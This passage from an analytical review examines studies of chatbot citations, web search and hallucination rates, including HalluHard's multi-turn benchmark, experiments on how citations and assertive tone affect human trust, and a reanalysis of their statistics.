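| Average | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

Workers rated YouChat the most useful, although its citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine. Liu and colleagues report that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96 between usefulness and citation accuracy.

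That overstates the evidence, because the −0.96 can be reproduced from the four averages in the table, so it compares four search engines rather than thousands of answers. With four data points, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The correlation between usefulness and the share of supported sentences is only −0.53, which could easily be chance. The averages also don't show whether answers with worse citations seemed more useful within a single search engine.

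The researchers suggest that copying explains the pattern. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources, so its citations were accurate but its answer was useless. The CTRL models that recited their passages had the same problem. If so, workers marked Bing Chat down for irrelevance and did not reward the other search engines for bad citations.

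The audit shows that answers can score high on usefulness even when very little of their content is supported. Liu and colleagues did not try to measure how many of the unsupported sentences were false.

### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the tone of replies rather than their citations. Five language models summarized news articles, described products and explained how to do things. For some replies, a hidden instruction told the model to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the replies, a second scored overall quality, and a third scored assertiveness.

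The researchers also carefully checked some of the replies themselves to estimate the true error rates. This table excludes replies in which the model refused to answer.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | First rate as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

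Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive replies, where the researchers found the most. Ranking the three groups by the crowdworkers' marks would have reversed the correct order.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Judging from the percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 replies per group, so the difference between their rates for cautious and assertive replies is only 1.6 standard errors. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers was 17 points wider for assertive replies than for cautious ones, which is a little over two standard errors. The researchers may also have guessed the instruction from a reply's tone and judged assertive replies more strictly. The cautious instruction also tended to make replies shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

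Letting raters search evidently doesn't ensure that they find errors. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay suggests that they had little time to do so. They received £0.60 for checking two replies for seven kinds of error, and median pay across the study was over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes for both replies.

General impressions affected the error ratings too. The researchers sometimes showed workers a reply that the model had written for a different request. These replies were irrelevant but no less true, yet workers were more likely to mark them as factually wrong. Overall quality scores were strongly correlated with assertiveness (0.68), though this may be because better replies sound more assertive.

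Hosking and colleagues did not study retrieval, so it isn't clear which way tone would bias a comparison of chatbots with and without it. A chatbot that has found a relevant page may sound more certain. InstructGPT admitted ignorance about recent news more often than BlenderBot 3, which could search. But in a sample of Search Arena replies that summarized information, the chatbots with search stated limitations or uncertainties more often than the one without it (72% against 52%). Raters who don't check the replies will overstate the benefits of retrieval if it makes replies more assertive and understate them if it makes replies more cautious.

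### Reasons to prefer a reply with citations

Raters may be right to prefer answers with more citations, because a chatbot that finds more relevant pages will have more to cite and may also write a better answer. In Search Arena, one Perplexity model won 63.9% of its comparisons when it drew on more search results and 57.6% when it drew on fewer. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for differences in strength between chatbots, but not for a single chatbot searching more successfully on some questions than on others. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely correlational rather than causal".

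Users may also reasonably value being able to check a claim. A link to a dosage table is useful to someone about to take the medicine, even if most readers never open it. Being able to check is a good reason to vote for a reply with links, but it doesn't make the reply's claims more likely to be true.

Few people seem to click on cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked people's browsing and found that only 1% of visits to Google pages with an AI-written summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary. The study counted only the first three sources. People may also check sources more when they are judging a reply than when they are searching.

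### Adding links to identical text

An experiment can avoid hidden differences in quality by showing everyone the same text but giving links to only some people. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, did this with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read AI-written answers about subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, then rated them on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness. Some participants saw links, which the researchers randomly chose to be either valid or invalid, such as broken or invented ones.

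Links significantly increased trust, and their validity made no significant difference. The text was the same with and without links, so better writing can't explain the increase. But the increase was significant for only three of the nine questions, those about inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI. People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so some did use the chance to check.

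In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase of 0.4 points is small, about a sixth of the standard deviation, and a single citation produced most of it.

Some participants got random citations, taken from other people's questions. Ding and colleagues' estimates hardly support their claim that citations raised trust even when they were random. Having citations added 0.39 points and having random ones subtracted 0.27, which leaves a gain of only 0.13, about one standard error even if all the answers are independent. Participants saw only numbers such as [1] unless they hovered over them to reveal the web address, which they did for just 9.8% of answers with citations.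 For the other 90%, random and valid citations looked identical, so differences between the people in the two groups may explain much of the 0.27-point penalty.

Neither experiment measured whether links make people overlook false claims. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) came closer by showing 5,151 people a screenshot of a correct or incorrect chatbot answer. One incorrect answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another multiplied force by mass to get acceleration. Some screenshots included source icons or a statement of the chatbot's confidence.

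People were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 out of 5 on average, and incorrect ones 3.63. Among those who saw a statement of confidence, high confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as actual correctness did. Source icons had little effect. Answers with them had the highest perceived accuracy, but no difference between the kinds of indicator was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the indicators no longer affected trust.

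This is evidence against a large effect of citations, but each participant saw only a screenshot and one answer. Warren and colleagues also used incorrect answers that differed obviously from the correct ones, whereas a chatbot that uses retrieval may make subtler mistakes.

Citations can also help people judge more accurately if they make the evidence easy to see. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), participants rated statements about visitors to an online shop, such as how much of the traffic from one age group came through email. Next to each statement, some participants saw a citation showing the steps and results behind it, while others saw computer code or nothing. In the first experiment, 90 people rated only correct statements, and the citations raised perceived accuracy from 0.93 to 2.55 on a scale from −3 to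 3. In the second, 90 other people rated ten statements, four of which were wrong. Participants with citations rated the wrong statements as less accurate than the other groups did.

However, the second experiment marked every wrong statement and the conflicting evidence in red. It shows people heed a reliable warning, but a chatbot can't provide one for mistakes it doesn't detect. Law and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on general factual questions, in which clickable links reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, especially when the display highlighted inconsistencies. So citations don't always mislead, and their effect probably depends on whether people look at the evidence behind them.

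### Separating looks from content

To measure what retrieval does to a chatbot's accuracy, a study needs to vary three things independently: the text, the citations and whether raters check. It could work as follows:

1. Have the same model answer the same questions with and without retrieval, and have experts check every claim beforehand.
2. Show each retrieval-based reply to some raters with its citations and to others without them, leaving the text unchanged.
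3. Randomly assign raters either to judge from reading alone or to look up every claim and record the evidence they found.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted an answer less were more likely to check its citations. A study that measures the effect of checking therefore has to assign which raters check, because comparing those who chose to check with other participants would mix the effect of checking with the effect of the doubts that led to it.

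A made-up example shows why all the groups are needed. Suppose 40% of replies without retrieval and 20% of replies with it contain a false claim. Raters who look up the claims catch 90% of these replies. Raters who only read the replies catch 30%, or 15% if the replies have citations.

| Reply | Flagged by raters who only read | Flagged by raters who check |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 12% | 36% |
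| Retrieval, citations hidden | 6% | 18% |
| Retrieval, citations shown | 3% | 18% |

A typical study would compare the top and bottom rows of the middle column and report that retrieval cut false claims by three-quarters. The true reduction is half, and the rest of the apparent reduction occurs because citations make raters less alert. Comparing the lower two rows reveals this effect because their text is identical. Distinguishing 6% from 3% would take about 750 independent replies per group, although comparing two versions of the same replies could reduce that number.

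The same design could test the citations by replacing some with irrelevant links, which raters should notice if they check. It could also test tone by comparing cautious and assertive versions of each reply that make the same claims. Hosking and colleagues' instructions changed the claims along with the tone, so an editor would have to write these versions and the experts would have to confirm that their claims matched.

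## Multi-turn tests of recent models with and without web search

By late 2025, leading chatbots were far stronger than those in the earlier studies, and many could search the web. In one test, researchers asked two of them hard questions and required citations. Web search halved the share of unsupported claims for one chatbot and cut it by more than a quarter for the other, but 30% to 38% of the claims checked were still unsupported. In some subjects, search made no clear difference. Ordinary conversations are easier, but the best human ratings of them cover chatbots from 2023.

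### Three hard questions in a row

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) tests chatbots in conversations of three questions and three answers. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. After the chatbot answers, a second language model plays the user and writes a natural follow-up question, then another after the next answer.

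In an example on the project's website, the user asks what it means for a language model to hallucinate, then for a simple way to test for it. The chatbot recommends SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and cites the paper that introduced it. The chatbot also says that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but it says the answers should not change over time, so the claim counts as hallucinated.

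Outside coding, a hallucination here is a claim that its cited source doesn't support, whether or not the claim is true.

### From answer to verdict

To save money, the researchers used only 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine. Software then checked each answer in five steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** A language model lists every claim that comes with a citation. It skips sources that the answer merely mentions, as well as admissions of uncertainty.
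2. **Take a sample.** The software picks five claims at random, or all of them if there are fewer. This gives up to 1,500 claims per subject for each chatbot.
3. **Fetch the source.** The automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, searches the web for the cited work and opens the full text, including PDFs. It can search again if it needs more evidence.
4. **Check the reference.** The source must exist and match every detail in the citation.
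5. **Check the content.** The source must support the whole claim. Partial support counts as failure.

A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. For law, a claim counts as not hallucinated under the judge's instructions if the judge can't open the source, for example because a website blocks access. A chatbot that often cites inaccessible pages could therefore appear to hallucinate less than it does. But a trivial error is enough to fail the reference check. The judge rejected one physics citation because it gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645.

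The new judge reads the full text of a source, while SAFE, an earlier automated checker, relies on the short excerpts that a search engine displays. In about half the cases where the new judge assessed the content correctly and SAFE didn't, SAFE had too little of the source text to assess it. For example, SAFE rejected a claim about how certain hypothetical particles affect a rare decay because the excerpts didn't mention that effect. The cited review article discussed it, and the new judge accepted the claim.

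For coding, the judge instead reads the whole answer, because a function may be defined a few lines before it is used and checking it in isolation would produce false alarms. The judge looks for packages that don't exist, wrong installation instructions, and functions that don't exist or work differently from how the answer uses them. An answer with even one such error counts as hallucinated.

The coding rates are therefore shares of answers, while the others are shares of claims, and the published average mixes the two. This difference matters when comparing these rates with older ones. If 30% of claims failed independently, 83% of answers with five claims would contain at least one failure. The 7.9% rate for the best retrieval model in the 2021 study was the share of whole replies that contained false claims.

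### Web search on and off

Only two of the tested models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode (released December 2025), have results both with and without search. The researchers did not test Google's Gemini with search because the judge couldn't open the links Gemini returned, and the open-weight models they tested had no built-in search.

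| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search lowered Opus's average by 30 points. By comparison, Opus without search was 20 points better than Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test. For GPT-5.2, search lowered the average by 16 points, while turning on its reasoning mode lowered it by only 5.

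Nearly all of Opus's improvement came from research and medicine, where it had failed on more than four in five claims. The hallucination rate rose in two cases, by 3.3 points for Opus on coding and by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on law. Each increase is only about 1.2 or 1.3 standard errors even if all the items are independent, so neither is good evidence that search caused harm.

Rates also varied by similar amounts when the researchers reran some models at a different temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Opus's rate for law changed by 1.3 points, and the rate for GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, changed by as much as 4.8.

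Still, search evidently helped much less in these two cases than elsewhere. The figures rule out a fall in GPT-5.2's legal rate as large as Opus's 12 points, and a fall in Opus's coding rate close to GPT-5.2's 16 points. Most of Opus's increase in coding came from one language, Elixir, where its rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%. GPT-5.2's coding rate fell in all four languages tested.

Search may have changed the hallucination rate in law so little partly because GPT-5.2 already did fairly well there without it. The legal rate also depended a lot on reasoning effort. It was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. The comparison with search used medium, the default, and any other setting would have changed the legal rate more than search did.

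### Missing references and unsupported content

For research questions, the researchers reported reference failures and content failures separately. With search, the share of Opus's claims with a missing or wrong reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%.

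These categories overlap because when a reference fails, the judge normally fails the content too, since no verified source supports it. This makes content failures look more common, relative to reference failures, than they would if each claim were counted once. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall rate leaves the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but misreport its contents.

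| Model | All hallucinated claims | Missing or wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, no search | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Opus 4.5, search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from better references. It misreported real sources in 47.2% of its claims without search and 46.2% with it. But more of its claims had a correct reference with search, so the share of those claims that misreported their source fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

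The researchers suggest that the two models differ in what they read, since Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources while GPT more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model that has seen only a paper's title and abstract can cite the paper correctly and still guess wrong about its methods, an error the judge would detect because it could open the PDF.

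If this explanation is right, Opus's advantage depends partly on choosing sources that are easier to read. The test doesn't score the quality of sources, although an encyclopedia article is a worse source than the original paper for some purposes. Users may find unsupported citations to real papers harder to notice than invented ones, because the link works and the title fits. Search Arena's users tended to favor replies with more citations, even irrelevant ones.

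### Errors carried into later turns

In law, research and medicine, the models hallucinated more in later answers. Fan and colleagues think this is because a model generates each answer from the whole conversation so far, including its own mistakes, and builds on those mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many of the incorrect references in a model's first answers to research questions reappeared in its later answers.

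| Model, without search | Incorrect references in first answers | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |

The share ranged from about 4% to 20% across the seven models they counted. Some errors clearly carry over, but most models had too few to explain much of a rise. Opus repeated 10 references, while the judge checked up to 1,000 claims from Opus's second and third answers. Unless several claims relied on each repeated reference, the repeats would add only a percentage point or two to the rate.

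A mistake can also carry over into a later answer without the reference that first came with it. A chatbot that has misdescribed a court ruling may base its next answer on that description but cite other cases. The count of repeated references would not include this mistake.

Another possible cause is that the follow-up questions were harder. Someone who starts with a general legal question may ask about an exception and then a case that applied it, so each answer requires more obscure knowledge. Researchers could separate the two causes by correcting the errors in a chatbot's first answer, asking the same follow-up question, and comparing the new answer with the original one.

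In coding, hallucination became less common in later answers. The researchers explain that coding conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or speeding up one query. A narrow task gives the model fewer chances to invent functions. This exception shows that the content of follow-up questions can outweigh any tendency to build on earlier errors. It also suggests that the questions may have contributed to the rise in the other subjects.

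The generated follow-ups also slightly complicate the comparison between search and no search. Each follow-up responds to the chatbot's previous answer, so the two versions of Opus got the same opening question but could get different second and third questions.

### How closely the judge matched people

Two postgraduates independently checked about 120 claims from 10 answers to research questions. They took roughly 10 hours, or at least two minutes per claim, which is much longer than Finch and colleagues' raters had.

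In the first step, extracting the claims, the software found all 120 claims that both people had identified. It also found seven valid claims that one or both had missed, and included one that it should have left out.

The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgments about content and with the judge on 87.9%. Treating the claims as independent gives approximate 95% intervals of 86% to 96% and 81% to 93%, respectively. The uncertainty is actually larger because the claims came from only 10 answers.

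How far 92.5% agreement exceeds chance depends on what share of claims were unsupported. Kappa would be 0.85 if half were unsupported and 0.72 if 84% were, as for Opus without search. Either value would be good agreement for this kind of task.

Most disagreements were about how literally a source must support a claim. One postgraduate wanted the claim's terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. The judge was inconsistent in the same way. It rejected a claim that cited the psychologist Carol Dweck on treating struggle as part of learning, because the claim added sample questions for a physics class that weren't in Dweck's book, but the postgraduates accepted it. In a legal example, the judge was too lenient and accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the cited ruling on the name "Fish-Fri" didn't state.

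The legal example comes from a second check, in which one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims. The reviewer agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content, though seeing each verdict first may have made agreement more likely. When the judge was wrong about a reference, the most common reason was that it hadn't found enough evidence. For example, it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers of a real appeals court decision. Some of the legal claims counted as hallucinations were therefore not hallucinations.

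These checks are enough to support the largest result. If the judge disagrees with people on 12% of claims, its rate can differ from theirs by at most 12 points. Even if the disagreement were 19%, the top of the range above, and every error raised Opus's rate without search and lowered it with search, search would still reduce Opus's rate for research questions by 16 points, instead of the measured 54.

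They can't support conclusions about small differences, such as the 2-point rise in GPT-5.2's legal rate. Ten answers are also too few to show whether the judge makes different mistakes when a chatbot can search. The two checks covered neither the separate method for coding nor medicine, where the reported benefit was as large as in research.

### Why hard questions give high rates

The benchmark's questions are deliberately hard because easier tests no longer distinguish the best models. They cover subjects where details matter and are often obscure. Models must also cite sources, which adds a way to fail that is usually absent from everyday requests, such as help with an email. A rate of 30% on these questions therefore doesn't mean that everyday chats will be 30% unsupported.

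A smaller experiment shows that the choice of questions affects how often models hallucinate. The researchers put 350 short questions to several models without asking for long answers. Some questions were about real but little-known things, such as the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Others were about things the researchers had made up, such as the elevation of "Mount Everbriar". The models hallucinated more about the obscure real works and papers than about the invented ones. When asked about the invented ones, they more often admitted that they didn't know.

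The researchers propose that a little-known work appears in the training text enough for a model to recognize it, but not enough for it to answer correctly. An invented title doesn't appear at all, so the model is more likely to detect that something is wrong. They didn't test this directly. But if it's true, the same model could have a high or low hallucination rate depending on a benchmark's mix of the two kinds of questions.

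### Real conversations from 2023

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, measured hallucination in conversations that people had for their own reasons. They used 400 conversations, each with two questions and two replies, from a public collection of a million. Raters marked 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%) as hallucinated, and 163 of the conversations (40.8%) contained at least one such reply.

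This rate is almost the same as the 30.2% for Opus 4.5 with search, but only by coincidence. The conversations took place between April and August 2023, and 45.75% of them were with Vicuna-13b, a small open model. Only five of the 400 were with GPT-4. The study therefore doesn't measure the rate for the chatbots people use now.

"Hallucination" also covers three different things in this study:

| Type | What the reply conflicts with | Replies | Share of all replies |
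|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-conflicting | Established knowledge about the world | 157 | 19.6% |
| Input-conflicting | The user's request | 85 | 10.6% |
| Context-conflicting | The conversation or the reply itself | 9 | 1.1% |

The first row is the closest to a rate of false claims. The second includes replies that do not address the user's request. For example, when a user asked how to make amphetamines, the chatbot described what amphetamine is. The raters labeled this a hallucination, though the description might be entirely accurate and avoiding the request was arguably sensible.

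The three raters came from the research team and its professional network, had computing degrees, and received training. All three labeled the first 200 conversations, and the lead rater settled disagreements. One rater labeled the other 200 alone. Fleiss's kappa was 0.59 for whether a reply was hallucinated. If the first 200 conversations had about the same hallucination rate as the whole set, two raters would have agreed on roughly 82% of replies. The paper doesn't describe what sources the raters consulted, so they may have missed some plausible-sounding errors.

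The sample is not fully representative either. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, and removed unsafe conversations and groups dominated by coding or fiction. They sorted the rest by topic and picked the most typical conversations from each group, which gives a broad mixture but may leave out unusual questions.

The rate varied between topics. It was 60% both for math and number problems and for questions about dates and times, 36% for medical and health information, 18% for the group that included cooking, and zero for jokes. Some groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the differences suggest that web search would help more with some errors than with others. Stating today's date requires outside information, while avoiding arithmetic mistakes requires better reasoning or a calculator.

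The study also had six language models try to detect the hallucinations without any sources. The best, Qwen-3-32B, caught 65% of the hallucinated replies, but the raters had accepted 37% of the replies it flagged. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of error, was 64 out of 100. Two human raters compared with each other in the same way scored only 74 on average. Some of the model's apparent mistakes may therefore reflect doubtful labels, which no detector could match perfectly.

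### Tests of later models

Chatbots have improved quickly since these tests. Without search, the average hallucination rate on the hard questions was 64.8% for GPT-5-thinking, released in August 2025, and 53.8% for its successor, released four months later. The figures from the February 2026 comparison of search with no search therefore can't be applied to later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A stronger model may know more without searching, leaving fewer errors for search to correct, but it may also search more thoroughly.

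AI laboratories often test their own models only with web search or only without it. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to the card, all three tests for false factual claims were run without web search. On one set of difficult human-written questions, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. The older Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly.

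The 27.0% is a rate of false answers to short questions, so it can't be compared with the rates of unsupported claims above. Anthropic's main measure subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which gives Mythos Preview a score of about 33. The measure rewards a model for admitting uncertainty instead of guessing, but it doesn't show how many of the wrong answers a search would have prevented.

Other tests only test models with web search. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes one in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI asked six models about the daily news. The models' answers were generally accurate, especially when the questions were in English and contained no false information. They had the most trouble finding the relevant reports. On research questions, by contrast, GPT-5.2 usually cited a real paper but often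 misreported its contents.
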